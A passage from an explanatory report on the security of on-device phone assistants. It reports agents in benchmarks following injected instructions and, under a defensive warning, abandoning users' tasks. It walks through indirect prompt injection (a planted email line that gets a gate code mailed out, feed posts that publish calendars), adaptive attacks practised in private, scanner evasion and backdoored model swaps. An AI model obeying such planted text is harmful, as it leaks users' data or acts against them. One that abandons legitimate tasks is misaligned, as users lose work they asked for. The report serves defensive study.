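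Unlocking a phone shows that someone with the right face, finger or passcode is present, but not that this person wants the photo deleted. The calendar invitation in the timer example works on an unlocked phone, and the jealous partner who knows the passcode can also satisfy the policy. If the phone asked for confirmation, the owner would at least learn of the deletion in the first case, but in the second the partner would confirm it.

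### Whose authority does the assistant use?

An action across apps can combine the authority of the user and of two programs. *„Hey Siri, wer hat Ja gesagt?“* (Ben, 2026), on the German site ifun.de, describes how Siri can send a photo through a messenger that has no access to the photo library. The user has the right to share the photo, Siri can read the library, and the messenger has the account and the connection to the recipient. Neither the messenger's permissions nor the user's tap on a share button explains how the photo was sent.

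This arrangement follows the principle of least privilege fairly well when the user asked to share the photo, because the messenger receives that photo without needing access to the other 10,000. But if the user didn't ask, Siri has given a private photo to an app that the sandbox would have prevented from accessing it.

On Android, a declared function runs inside the target app, with that app's permissions. Suppose an assistant has no permission to read contacts but may call a function in an address book app. The address book can read the contacts and return a phone number, so the assistant gets the number anyway. This is often what the user wants, but it makes the address book responsible for deciding which requests to answer.

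The address book has little information for making that decision. Android gives it the calling assistant's name and signing information, so it can refuse untrusted assistants. It can't determine whether the user asked for the number or a stranger's email led the model to request it. The finance service in the invoice attack described earlier had the same problem, since the call came from an authorized program and the service couldn't check what had prompted it.

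UI automation uses even more of the app's authority, including the account the user is signed in to. A grocery app not adapted for assistants receives taps and typed text, and its server receives an order from the customer's account. If the assistant orders 40 cartons of milk, the shop has no obvious reason to think the customer didn't choose them.

| | AppFunctions | Android's UI automation | App Intents with Siri |
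|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the action available? | The app's developer | No one; it is already on the screen | The app's developer |
| What does the user approve? | The assistant's access to an app, unless it comes with the phone | A session, or all future sessions | Individual actions that the phone rates as high-risk |
| Whose permissions apply inside the target app? | The target app's | The target app's, with its signed-in account | The target app's, with data that Siri may add |
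| What does the target app learn about the request? | Which assistant sent it, and the arguments | Taps and text | The action and its arguments |

In all three columns, the user authorizes the action only indirectly, either through a past choice in a dialog or through the request that the model interpreted. None of these checks compares the action with that request.

### Permissions for one app, tasks for several

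App permissions suit programs with a fixed set of jobs, but much of an assistant's value comes from moving information between unrelated apps.

The number of routes data can take between apps grows much faster than the number of permissions. Suppose the user connects an assistant to ten apps, each with one function that reads data and one that writes or sends it. The user has made ten decisions, but the assistant can now move data from any of the ten apps to any of the other nine, which makes 10 × 9 = 90 routes. With 20 apps, there are 380. Nobody has asked the user about any of these routes, and a list of 380 questions would be useless.

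In the noodle example, the user wants Lisa's ingredients to go from the email app to the shopping list. The assistant needs a grant for each app to do this. The same two grants would let it copy a hospital letter from the email app into the list, which the user may share with flatmates. Every check in the system server would pass, because the caller, the permission, the grants and the functions are the same and only the text is different.

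The order of actions can matter as much as the combination. Reading a public web page and then searching private email is fairly safe if the assistant only displays the result. But if the assistant reads private email and then searches the web, it may put the email's contents into the search terms. Per-app permissions don't distinguish between these two sequences.

Android's history could help someone reconstruct what happened, because it can group calls from the same conversation, but it comes too late to stop the hospital letter. A confirmation that showed where the text came from and who would see it would be more useful, for example "Copy seven ingredients from Lisa's email to the list you share with Tom and Priya?" The user could compare this directly with the request. A dialog with only "Add items to shopping list?" leaves out both details.

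Strict mode in Android's UI automation is a step towards permission for a single task. If the assistant requests a session for the pizza app alone, it can't act in the photo gallery during that session, even if the user has let it work there before. But it can press any button in the pizza app. A task that needs both apps would need a session that includes both, and photos could then end up in the order.

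A fixed set of permissions probably cannot solve this completely, because users express their intentions mainly in short requests that leave a great deal out. Someone who asks an assistant to "sort out dinner with Mike" probably wants it to read the calendar and send an invitation, but it is unclear, perhaps even to them, whether they also want it to cancel a conflicting appointment.

### An app that could pose as the user

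In the summer of 2026, an app could get around Siri AI's confirmations by imitating both the user's request and the user's consent. Guilherme Rambo, a developer and security researcher, discovered the flaw while Apple was testing macOS 27. In his demonstrations on a Mac, an app obtained private photos and location data, and unlocked a door lock connected to Apple Home.

Siri was a confused deputy. It had permission to access the photos, and the app, which did not, got Siri to use that permission on its behalf. Siri's mistake differed slightly from that of Hardy's compiler, which used its own permission to carry out a user's instruction. Siri misidentified who was giving the instruction.

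The fault was in the ordinary software that checked the app's permissions, so a more intelligent model would not have prevented it. The sandbox kept the app away from the photo library, but the app did not have to break out, because Siri was outside the sandbox and could fetch things from there. Before assistants had such broad access, a program that impersonated the user to Siri would have gained much less.

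Rambo reported the flaw to Apple on 31 July, and Apple fixed it during the beta, so people who waited for the finished version of macOS 27 never had it on their Macs. Apple's security notes for macOS 27 list the flaw as CVE-2026-43736, according to Ben. Mendes (2026), in *macOS 27 Golden Gate, macOS Tahoe 26.7, and macOS Sequoia 15.8*, counted more than 200 vulnerabilities fixed across the Mac updates of 14 September, the day the finished version came out. Rambo did not show that the attack worked on an iPhone.

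A confirmation is reliable only if the user's answer reaches the system by a route that no other program can imitate, which security engineers call a trusted path. Android's block on automating permission dialogs serves the same purpose. Android also filters touches on its consent windows for UI automation, to stop another app from placing a misleading window on top and tricking the user into tapping the button underneath.

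### How much does a confirmation protect?

Even when the user is certainly the one answering a permission request, they may not have read it. Felt, Ha and colleagues studied this in *Android Permissions* (2012), when Android still showed a list of permissions before each installation. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the list. In the online survey, 3% of respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

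Android has since moved its riskier permissions to separate dialogs that appear when an app needs them. This makes the question more specific, but people see such dialogs repeatedly and may respond to them less over time, an effect called habituation. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect in a three-week field experiment in which participants saw privacy warnings about permissions as they installed apps on their mobile devices. Participants heeded the warnings less as the weeks passed, but the decline was much smaller among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

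*Android Permissions Remystified* (2015) examines a different weakness. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues recorded how apps on 36 people's phones used protected data, and later asked the participants about particular occasions. At least 80% would have liked to block at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of the requests. They had installed the apps and accepted their permissions, but those general permissions covered many specific uses they didn't want. An assistant's standing access to Messages creates the same problem on a larger scale.

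All three studies concern app permissions, so their percentages may not carry over to assistants. Users might give more attention to a question from Siri about a task they just requested than to a list of permissions shown before they install an app. They might also give it less, because they expect a question at that point and want the task done.

The effect of asking more often can be written as a simple product. If c is the share of harmful actions that trigger a confirmation, and d is the share of those confirmations that the user declines, then:

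**share of harmful actions stopped = c × d**

An assistant that asks about every action asks about all the harmful ones (c = 1). If its users are so used to tapping "Yes" that they decline only 20% of harmful actions, it stops 20%. Suppose another assistant asks only about actions it evaluates as risky, which include 70% of the harmful ones, and its users, who see few questions, decline 60% of those. It stops 42%. These numbers are invented, but asking less could protect people more in this way, so Apple's risk evaluation is a reasonable response to habituation. The gain depends on how well the evaluation recognises harmful actions. If it recognised only 30% of them, the second assistant would stop 18%, slightly fewer than the first.

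Choosing Always Allow on Android spares the user a permission dialog before every session, but someone who chooses it while ordering a pizza won't see that dialog in sessions months later either. The user then has to catch more of the assistant's mistakes at the separate confirmation before a purchase.

The content of the question matters too. "Send message to Ben?" is easy to approve because the user did ask for a message to Ben. To notice the sentence about chemo, the user has to read the full message. A spoken confirmation in a car makes this harder, especially if the assistant reads out only the recipient's name.

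Some actions need less protection because the user can reverse them. Apple points out that deleting a photo is especially risky if the app has no undo function. Loose Leaf could keep deleted photos in a recovery folder for 30 days, which would give a user who approved a deletion without looking time to restore them. An app can't offer a similar grace period once a door has been unlocked or Ben has read a message.

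## What happens when the assistant reads text written by an attacker?

A phone assistant reads a lot of text that its user did not write, including emails, calendar invitations, web pages and posts. An attacker can use any of these for indirect prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need access to the phone, and often needs only the user's email address.

In a prompt injection, the user asks for something harmless and an outsider redirects the assistant. Jailbreaking is different because the person typing is trying to get the model to produce content its maker has forbidden, and usually wants the result. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, writes that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a program treats a visitor's text as part of a database command.

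### Why a local model doesn't stop it

Models have trouble telling trusted instructions from untrusted text because, as Willison explains, the software joins everything into one sequence of tokens before the model processes it. This is true on both phones and servers.

Suppose a courier's driver needs a gate code, which the user once sent to a neighbour. An attack could go like this:

1. A stranger sends the user an email about a parcel. One line in it tells AI assistants to reply with the gate code.
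2. The phone downloads the email, as it would any other.
3. The user asks, "When is my parcel coming?" The assistant puts the email into the prompt, together with older messages about deliveries, including the one to the neighbour.
4. The local model follows the stranger's line and produces a tool call for a reply containing the code.
5. The mail app sends the reply.

Removing the model maker's servers from the process doesn't stop any of these steps, because the company plays no part in them. The hostile text and the private data end up together in the phone's memory instead of in a data centre.

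Local inference helps the attacker in one respect, because someone who buys the same phone as the victim can test many wordings of an attack without facing the provider's logs and filters. The phone's usage quotas may slow this down.

### Changed arguments and changed actions

In its talk about the Loose Leaf tea app, Apple distinguishes two effects of an injection. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the arguments of an action. For example, a user wants to message their mother, and the injection replaces her address with the attacker's. In action poisoning, the attacker changes which action the assistant takes. For example, the user asks only for a summary of an email, but the assistant opens a malicious web page with the email's text added to its URL.

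A check on the type of action can catch the second attack, since summarising an email doesn't require opening a web page, but it can't catch the first, because the user did ask to send a message. To stop data poisoning, something has to compare the recipient with the request, which may be only "Tell Mum I'll be late". In that case, the phone has to get her address from the contacts app rather than from text the model has just read.

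### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that are dangerous in combination:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate with the outside world in a way that could carry the data out

An assistant that reads the user's email has access to both private messages and messages from strangers. If it can also send email, an attacker could use it to steal private information. Removing any one of these three abilities prevents this kind of theft. Without tools, for example, the assistant might still give a false summary, but it couldn't send a gate code from the inbox to anyone.

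The third capability can be hard to spot. An app that loads an image from the web sends the image's address to a server, and that address can contain stolen text. A link can do the same if the user taps it. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such attacks, including ChatGPT, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app for the iPhone. The makers fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by blocking the way data was sent out, but the models remained vulnerable to new injections.

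Apple widens the third capability to include any action with side effects. An injection that deletes photos or unlocks a door causes harm without sending data anywhere, and it may not need access to private data either.

The combination of reading messages from strangers, seeing private data and acting in apps was a known problem for Siri well before iOS 27. In *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features*, Willison (2025) suspected that Apple had delayed the planned Siri, which would do all three, because of security. He called this a hunch, and Apple had said only that the work was taking longer than expected.

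### A threat model for a tea party

Apple uses an app called Loose Leaf to teach threat modelling. The app's agent organises tea parties by finding a free date in the calendar, choosing guests and teas, and ordering the tea. Threat modelling here means listing what goes into the prompt, marking what an outsider could have written, and then examining what each action could do.

| What goes into the prompt | Who can write it | Does Apple mark it as untrusted? |
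|---|---|---|
| The developer's instructions | The developer | No |
| The user's request | The user | No |
| Past tea orders | The app, from the user's purchases | No |
| Stored tea recipes | The user, and possibly friends | No |
| Upcoming calendar events | Anyone who can send an invitation | Yes |
| The friend feed | Any of the user's friends | Yes |

Apple's rule of thumb is that any input from an outside party is open to attack, so the recipes look doubtful too. Loose Leaf lets people send each other recipes, so a stored recipe could contain a friend's text, or text that someone else sent to the friend. The agent also looks at friends' profiles to choose the guests and teas, but the profiles aren't in Apple's list, which shows that a source is easy to miss even in a small invented app.

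The agent has four actions:

| Action | Possible harm |
|---|---|
| Order tea | The user loses money |
| Post to the public feed and fetch new posts | Private information becomes public |
| Start a brewing timer | None directly, but the label can carry instructions into a later prompt |
| Delete a photo | The user loses the photo, especially if the app has no undo function |

The feed action deserves the most attention because it both brings in text from other people and publishes text. Those are two parts of the trifecta, and the user's calendar supplies the third. A post could contain instructions to publish the user's appointments, and the agent could follow them with the same tool it used to read the post.

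A developer could reduce this risk by splitting the tool into one that reads and one that posts. The app could then ask for confirmation only before posting. With the combined tool, the app would have to interrupt the user every time the agent needed to read the feed.

### How often do attacks succeed?

*Rotten Apples*, a report from RSAC, the company behind the RSA security conference, describes an attack that made Apple's on-device model produce text its filters should have blocked. The attack succeeded on 76 of 100 test prompts. The researchers assembled the prompts themselves and did not attack a real app, so the figure does not measure how often an attack would steal data or cause unwanted actions. A companion article, RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, projects that an attacker might have reached data in a fitness app and a video editor. RSAC saw no sign that anyone had used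 the attack, and Apple has since fixed the weakness.

Other researchers have measured what agents do when they operate Android apps through the screen. For *MobileWorldSafety*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built 142 tasks in 13 apps, including email, messages, a calendar and a shop. The user's request was always harmless, and the attack was in something the agent would naturally read. After each run, the researchers checked the simulated phone's state to see, for example, whether an email had gone to the attacker's address.

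All six models failed often. Gemini 3 Pro did worst, carrying out the attack at least in part in 66.9% of the runs in which it reached the hostile text, and completing the user's task safely in only 30.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the attack in 47.5%. Attacks in emails and text messages worked well against all the general-purpose models, perhaps because a message addressed to someone seems to call for a response. Attacks in the output of software tools worked least well.

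Letting a model reason for longer did not help either. Gemini 3 Flash followed 57.9% of attacks with reasoning mode on and 51.2% with it off. With reasoning on, it gave up on fewer tasks but more often carried out part of the attacker's instruction.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileProbe*, tested three agents on 83 attacks in 12 apps and found that success depended heavily on the attacker's effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell for only 6.8% of attacks based on fixed templates. When the researchers adapted each attack to the agent over up to 15 rounds, the rate rose to 85.1%, with an average of about eight trial runs per attack. An attacker with the same phone could run these trials in private.

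Nearly half of these attacks used fake dialogs inside unofficial copies of apps, which a stranger can't create just by sending an email. But the adapted attacks that used only ordinary text still succeeded 81.8% of the time. The user might not notice a successful attack, because Gemini still finished the user's task in 68.1% of the cases where an adapted attack succeeded, counting only tasks it could normally complete.

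Two more tests found very different attack success rates. *MIRAGE* (2026) used 1,111 samples of hostile text in content posted by app users. *Not an A11y* (2026) examined agents that read the screen through Android's accessibility functions, which Google built for screen readers and similar aids. When the MobileRun agent used Google's Gemma 4 model, 80% of attacks delivered in notifications and up to 95% of those in app content succeeded. Another model, Qwen 3.6, resisted several types of attack better.

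| Test | What the researchers tested | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Six models, 142 tasks | 40.4–66.9% |
| Jin and colleagues, fixed attacks | Three agents, 83 attacks | 6.8–34.5% |
| Jin and colleagues, adapted attacks | The same agents and tasks | 85.1–86.3% |
| *MIRAGE* | Five models, 1,111 samples | 23.0–30.2% |
| *Not an A11y* | MobileRun with Gemma 4, several types of attack | 50–95%, depending on the type |

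These rates do not predict how Siri or Gemini would perform. Chen and colleagues ran their agents without safety instructions or compulsory confirmations, and note that agents with such controls may behave differently. They tested models from 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones may do better. In these tests, a model's own judgement was a poor last safeguard, especially against an attacker who could practise.

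Attacks on the public web are much cruder so far. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Many came from website owners who wanted to keep AI companies from copying their content, and only 13 were attempts to extract secrets. But the survey could not cover private emails or calendar invitations, where an attacker can choose the victim.

### Do small models resist less well?

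A model that fits on a phone is much smaller than the best models on servers, so it might be easier to fool. The measurements conflict:

| Test | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, fixed attacks | 34.5% (GUI-Owl, 8 billion weights) | 6.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Jin and colleagues, adapted attacks | 85.1% (GUI-Owl) | 85.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Chen and colleagues | 40.4% (MAI-UI, 8 billion weights) | 66.9% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
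| *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* | 4.2% (small open models) | 1.2% (large open models) |

The best evidence that small models are weaker is in the first row, where GUI-Owl fell for the same simple attacks five times as often. The web survey tested 13 models on summarising pages containing real injections, and small models also followed the injection most often there. They warned about an injection in only 4.8% of runs, compared with 25.1% for commercial models. A warning did not always help, though, because in six runs a model recognised the injection and followed it anyway.

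Chen and colleagues' result seems to contradict this, but an agent can also appear safe because it is bad at carrying out tasks. MAI-UI failed to reach the hostile text in 53 of the 142 tasks, compared with 12 for Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers excluded those runs from the attack success rate, so the failures don't lower it directly. But the remaining tasks were probably the easier ones, and an agent that has trouble sending email for the user will also have trouble sending it for an attacker.

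Tests outside phones don't settle how a model's size affects its resistance to injected instructions. In *INFUSE* (2026), GPT-5 followed 26.3% of injections and the smaller GPT-5 Nano followed 8.4%. *RIPA* (2026) tested models that control robots, using three types of attack. All three always succeeded against a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, while two always succeeded and one never did against a Llama model with 8 billion.

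There is even less evidence about the models built into phones. None of the comparisons in the table includes Apple's models or Gemini Nano, and Apple's 3-billion-weight on-device model is much smaller than even the small phone agents tested. A reasonable guess is that small models fall for crude attacks more often, but that a determined attacker can defeat models of either size.

### Asking the model to be careful

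Apple divides defences into deterministic ones, which work the same way every time, and probabilistic ones, which only make an attack less likely to succeed. It advises developers to start with deterministic defences because their guarantees are easier to check.

Developers can mark untrusted text for the model, a technique Apple calls spotlighting. Apple's Foundation Models framework has a hook for this called historyTransform, which runs the developer's code each time before the model receives the conversation. In Loose Leaf, that code could put tags around posts from the feed to mark them as untrusted. This defense is probabilistic because the model may still follow instructions in a tagged post, and an attacker can write a post that counteracts the tags.

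Chen and colleagues tested a similar defence, an instruction to treat content in apps as untrusted. It reduced the attacks' success rate against Qwen3.5, a large model from Alibaba, from 51.6% to 37.0%. However, the number of tasks in which the agent resisted the attack but failed to do what the user wanted rose from 2 to 20, while the number it completed safely rose only from 58 to 60. The instruction mostly made the agent give up, which is safer than obeying the attacker but leaves the user's task undone.

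The researchers then added a scanner for injections and a check on risky actions before they ran. The success rate fell only a little further, to 35.7%, and the number of stalled tasks rose to 24. The scanner was good at recognising blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions, but it often missed attacks that looked like normal content, such as a message giving a new address for a delivery.

Even a very good scanner leaves a gap if the attacker can keep trying. If it blocks each attack with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attacks gets through is:

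**1 − pⁿ**

If a defense blocks each malicious email with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, an attacker who sends 20 has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Willison calls 95% a failing grade in web security. The real chance could be lower, because similar emails tend to fail together, or much higher, because the attacker can test wordings on their own phone until one works.

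Developers can also train a model to resist planted commands by showing it documents that contain them and rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. The robot tests suggest that this kind of learning can be narrow, since the small Llama model ignored explicit orders to drop its instructions but obeyed attacks in a different format. Chen et al. and Jin et al. compared finished models, which differ in many other ways, so their results can't show how much such training improves resistance or reduces usefulness.

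### Stopping the tool call

A deterministic check doesn't depend on whether the model detects the attack. Apple's framework has a hook for such checks too, called onToolCall, which runs after the model proposes a tool call and before the tool runs. If the developer's code reports an error, the tool never runs.

In Apple's example, the code asks the user before every tea order and lets all other tools run immediately. That protects the user's money, but if a developer copied the code unchanged, the assistant could still post to the public feed without asking. The check is in a hook that runs on every tool call, so the developer can add a rule for posts there.

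Instead of asking the user each time, the code could block any order above £30, or any message to someone who isn't on the guest list. Such rules also work against data poisoning, because they check the arguments as well as the type of action. They can't detect a wrong value within the limits, such as an order for £25 of the wrong tea.

### Redacting private data

Redaction removes private data, such as an address, before it reaches the model, so an injection can't extract it. In Apple's framework, developers can also use the historyTransform hook to replace the data with a placeholder. The change lasts for only one call to the model, so the code must repeat it before the next one.

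This defence is only as reliable as the code that finds the data. Deleting the address field from a past order is simple, but finding every address in a friend's messages is much harder, and a program that searches free text will miss some.

Redaction also removes information that the assistant may need. If Loose Leaf redacted all health information, the agent might serve a guest something they are allergic to. For some data, the developer can avoid this trade-off. The model doesn't need the user's address to choose a tea, so the ordering tool can add the address after the model has chosen.

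### Permissions for the task

A stricter approach limits the assistant to what the current task requires. Cai, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Who Grants the Agent Power?*, built a prototype called AgentSentry on a simulated Android phone. In their example, a user asks an agent to register for an app, and the agent has to fetch a verification code from an email. An attacker has added text to that email asking the agent to forward the user's private messages.

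1. AgentSentry turns the user's request into a temporary policy, based on templates. The agent may read emails from the app's domain, but may not send any.
2. The agent opens the email, reads the code and also follows the attacker's request.
3. AgentSentry intercepts the attempt to send an email, finds no rule that allows it, and blocks it.
4. The agent enters the code and finishes the registration. The policy then expires.

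The model was fooled, but the attack still failed. This was a single demonstration, though, without a success rate. The task also favoured the defence, because registering for an app never requires sending email. If the user had asked the agent to answer their emails, the policy would have had to allow sending, and the attacker could have tried to change the recipient or the text.

*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests a related system, CSAgent, on a larger scale. Developers prepare its rules in advance with a language model's help, and each rule covers one action and one purpose. For example, a rule for deleting a particular file can check the file's location, while a rule for a general clean-up might require a backup first. While the assistant runs, another model selects the purpose from the user's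 request, and ordinary software enforces the rule.

The researchers used AgentDojo, a set of tests in which assistants use tools for tasks such as banking and office work. The rules stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agents also completed fewer of the users' tasks while under attack:

| Type of task | Attack success, without and with rules | Tasks completed, without and with rules |
|---|---|---|
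| Banking | 45.1% → 0% | 59.7% → 41.0% |
| Slack, a workplace chat service | 85.7% → 0% | 64.8% → 18.1% |
| Travel | 51.4% → 7.9% | 27.1% → 32.1% |
| Office work | 6.4% → 0% | 63.4% → 50.7% |
| Average | 47.2% → 2.0% | 53.8% → 35.5% |

This is far better protection than Chen and colleagues got from warning the model, although the two teams used different tests. Usefulness fell partly because Gong and colleagues ended a task in their tests as soon as a rule blocked an action, whereas a real assistant could ask the user or try another way. The rules also made the AgentDojo tasks take 48% longer on average.

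The results for phones are less informative. CSAgent let through only 1.2% of the bad actions in its Android test and slowed the agent by less than 5%. But the researchers created those actions by pairing users' requests with actions that didn't match them, rather than by having an agent read hostile text and recording what it tried to do.

CSAgent treated the local calendar as trusted and email as untrusted. Apple's threat model treats the calendar as untrusted because anyone can send an invitation. Under CSAgent's settings, a stranger's instruction could become trusted by arriving as a calendar event.

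If the developer treated the whole calendar as untrusted, a rule that required confirmation after reading untrusted text would apply to every order, because Loose Leaf's agent needs the calendar for every tea party. The developer could avoid this by having ordinary code read the calendar and give the model only a list of free hours. A stranger could still make Saturday afternoon look busy, but couldn't use an invitation to give the agent instructions.

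## Can the model and the data be protected if the phone itself is compromised?

Rules like CSAgent's are ordinary software, so they work only while the phone's operating system runs them as intended. An attacker who takes over the kernel can switch off the rules and read the memory of every app. Researchers and phone makers are therefore looking for places on the phone that the kernel can't read, and for ways to fit a language model into them.

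### What is there to steal?

A phone with a server-based assistant already holds plenty of private data. A local assistant adds several things that an attacker might want:

- **The weights.** A company may have spent millions of dollars training them. A thief can use the model without paying, and can practise attacks on it in private.
- **The agent's instructions.** These include the system prompt and the code that decides when to use which tool. Abdollahi and colleagues cite earlier research in which even a partial leak made it much easier to write prompt injections for a particular agent.
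- **The prompt and the key-value cache.** Someone who gets either can find out what the assistant has just read.
- **The personal index**, along with any facts that the assistant has inferred.

The weights and instructions usually belong to companies, while the rest belongs to the user. A design can protect the company's property while leaving the user's messages exposed, or the other way round.

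An attacker may also want to alter the model. Abdollahi and colleagues cite research in which removing a single critical weight ruined a model's output. A careful attacker would make a less obvious change, such as swapping in a model that behaves normally until it reads a certain phrase. An app that uses a freely downloadable model has no secret weights to protect, but it still needs protection against such a swap.

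### Three attackers

A malicious app is the weakest of the three. It runs inside the sandbox, so it can't open another app's model file or read AICore's memory. But it can use whatever permissions the user has given it, and it may be able to plant text for the assistant to read.

If the same app exploits a flaw in the kernel, it can bypass the sandbox, because the kernel enforces it. Android uses the Linux kernel, which had about 40 million lines of code and 9,756 reported vulnerabilities as of September 2025 (*FlexServe*, Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Many of those flaws would be useless on a phone, and developers have fixed many others, but an attacker needs only one that works. The attacker can also be the phone's owner, who may break the restrictions on their own phone to get a company's model weights.

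The last attacker is a person holding the unlocked phone, such as the jealous partner described earlier. The assistant answers this person as it would answer the owner, so isolating the model's memory offers no protection.

Keeping the phone locked helps against a thief. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) describes several changes in Android 17. Supported phones allow fewer guesses at the PIN and impose longer waits between them. If the owner marks the phone as lost, a thief who knows the PIN also needs the owner's face or fingerprint to unlock it. These changes don't help against a partner who borrows the phone with permission.

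### How well do apps protect their models?

Apps have a poor record of protecting bundled models. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found most mobile apps left their models completely unprotected. The others encrypted the model files, but attackers could still extract the weights from memory. The earlier study covered an older generation of apps, so it doesn't show how many of today's apps with language models make the same mistakes.

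If an app doesn't protect its model, a thief can unpack the app on a computer and copy the model file. Encryption prevents that, but the app has to decrypt the weights in memory to run the model, and a compromised kernel can copy them from there. Apple's option to encrypt Core ML models presumably has the same limit, since it protects the stored file.

Theft of the model hardly matters for an app that bundles an unmodified copy of Gemma, because anyone can download Gemma. It matters more to a company that has trained its own version on medical or financial data.

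### Why a language model doesn't fit in TrustZone

A phone needs a trusted execution environment to keep weights away from the kernel even during inference. Hardware isolates this environment so that the main operating system can't read its memory. Phones with Arm processors usually use TrustZone.

TrustZone divides the processor's work into two "worlds". Android and its apps run in the normal world, while a small separate operating system and a few trusted programs run in the secure world. The hardware checks each memory access and blocks software in the normal world, including the kernel, from reading secure memory. The two worlds communicate through a monitor, a small program with more privilege than either operating system.

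Phone makers have mostly used the secure world for small jobs, such as managing cryptographic keys and preventing people from copying films. Running a language model there causes two problems.

The first is memory. TrustZone can protect only a few regions, eight on typical hardware, and each must be an unbroken stretch. Setting aside 8 GB permanently would leave too little for other apps. Claiming it only when needed is slow, because the operating system has to move other programs' data first.

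The other problem is that phones normally assign the NPU to the normal world when they start, so a model in the secure world can run only on the main processor.

Wang and colleagues measured the delays from starting a model in the secure world and from running it without the NPU. They used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, quantised to 8 bits. Starting it in the secure world added 11.6 seconds before the first word. Preparing the software took 2.3 seconds, claiming the memory took up to 4.2 seconds, decrypting the weights took 0.9 seconds, and reading the file took the rest. Without the NPU, the model then needed 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt.

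### TZ-LLM: loading the model while it runs

TZ-LLM, a prototype from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, shortens this wait by doing several jobs at once. A language model works through its layers in a fixed order, so the software knows which weights it will need next:

1. The normal operating system clears a block of memory next to the secure region.
2. It reads the encrypted weights of the next layers from storage into that block. It doesn't have the key to decrypt them.
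3. The secure world extends its region to cover the block and decrypts the weights there.
4. Meanwhile, the processor and the NPU calculate the layers that are already loaded.
5. After the answer, the secure world erases the memory and gives it back, starting with the last layers. The region stays in one piece, and the first layers can stay loaded for the next request.

If the phone did these jobs one after another, the time to the first word would be:

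**T = A + L + D + C**

A is the time for claiming memory, L for loading the file, D for decryption and C for the model's own calculations. If the jobs overlap, the limit is whichever part of the phone has the most to do:

**T ≥ max(L, A + D + P, C)**

The main processor has to claim the memory, decrypt the weights and run part of the calculation. In the Llama example, claiming the memory takes about 4.2 seconds, loading the weights takes about the same, and decrypting them takes 0.9. The NPU makes the prompt stage 12.5 times as fast, which cuts the calculation from 164 seconds to about 13. These four jobs would take roughly 22 seconds in sequence, and could approach 13 if they overlapped perfectly. In tests with a fifth of the weights already loaded and other programs competing for memory, TZ-LLM came within 10% of its theoretical limit.

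Sharing the NPU between the two worlds is difficult because its driver, the software that controls it, has an estimated 60,000 lines of code. Moving the whole driver into the secure world would add all that code to the trusted computing base. Wang and colleagues left the driver in the normal world, where it only schedules jobs. A second driver of about 1,000 lines starts the protected jobs from the secure world.

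Before each protected job, this small driver blocks the normal world from the NPU's controls, waits for any unfinished job to complete, and then gives the NPU access to secure memory. If the NPU got access earlier, the attacker's job might still be running and could copy the weights out.

With typical prompts, TZ-LLM produced its first word 5.2% to 28.3% later than an unprotected model that also had to load from storage. When the unprotected model was already in memory, the overhead reached 8.5 times, but it was only 13.0% to 18.9% with 512-token prompts because TZ-LLM could load its model during the longer calculation. A user would notice the delay on a quick question but probably not on a summary of a long group chat.

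TZ-LLM's design would suit some newer models less well. If a model uses only some of its weights for each request, as Apple's 20-billion-weight model does, TZ-LLM would still load all of them. Loading the unused weights would take time and memory, with no benefit unless a later request used them.

TZ-LLM was built to protect the company that owns the model. The weights and the cache stay in secure memory, but an ordinary app supplies the prompt from the normal world. A compromised kernel can read the user's messages there before they reach the model.

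### FlexServe: memory the kernel manages but can't read

Wu and colleagues, at the same university, approach memory differently. They use the processor's support for virtual machines, in which a privileged program called a hypervisor runs underneath the operating system.

Programs use virtual addresses, which page tables translate into locations on the memory chips one small block, or page, at a time. On a processor with a hypervisor, the kernel controls the first stage of this translation and the hypervisor controls the second. If the hypervisor removes a page from the second stage's table, the kernel can't reach that page through any address.

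Protected pages can therefore be scattered anywhere in memory. On its test board, FlexServe took 0.57 seconds to set aside 8 GB of scattered pages, compared with 6.44 seconds for an unbroken block. The kernel still manages the memory and can request pages back when other apps need them. Before returning them, FlexServe erases any weights, which it can reload later, and encrypts any cache and saves it to storage.

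Wang and colleagues had considered and rejected this method. The second translation slowed other programs in their tests by 2.0% on average and by up to 9.8%. The method also doesn't stop attacks through other chips in the phone, some of which can read memory without going through the main processor.

FlexServe addresses both objections but requires more trusted code. Its hypervisor removes the protected pages from the tables that those other chips use. It also switches the whole mechanism off when nobody has used the model for a while. Before the mechanism restarts, a component in TrustZone checks that no one has altered the hypervisor in the meantime. The restart takes about 3 milliseconds.

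*FlexServe* reports that its system produced the first word 10 times as fast as a simple TrustZone design without the NPU, but only 2.4 times as fast as a better design that used the NPU and overlapped jobs. The system generated text about 3% more slowly on average than a model with no protection. Other apps kept 97.2% of their normal performance in a test where they took turns with the model.

Wu and colleagues consider both the model's weights and the user's data worth protecting, but they admit that a compromised kernel can steal or change the prompt and answer if an ordinary app sends the request. The secure world protects the prompt and answer only if the program making the request also runs there, which messaging apps do not.

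FlexServe can sign a proof that a given answer came from a given prompt and model. A second device can check the signature, but the app on the compromised phone can't rely on the signature, because the attacker may have altered the app to skip the check.

### AgenTEE: a separate compartment for each company

An agent may combine one company's model with another's instructions and a third's travel app. These companies may not trust one another, and Abdollahi and colleagues assume that none of them trusts the phone's operating system.

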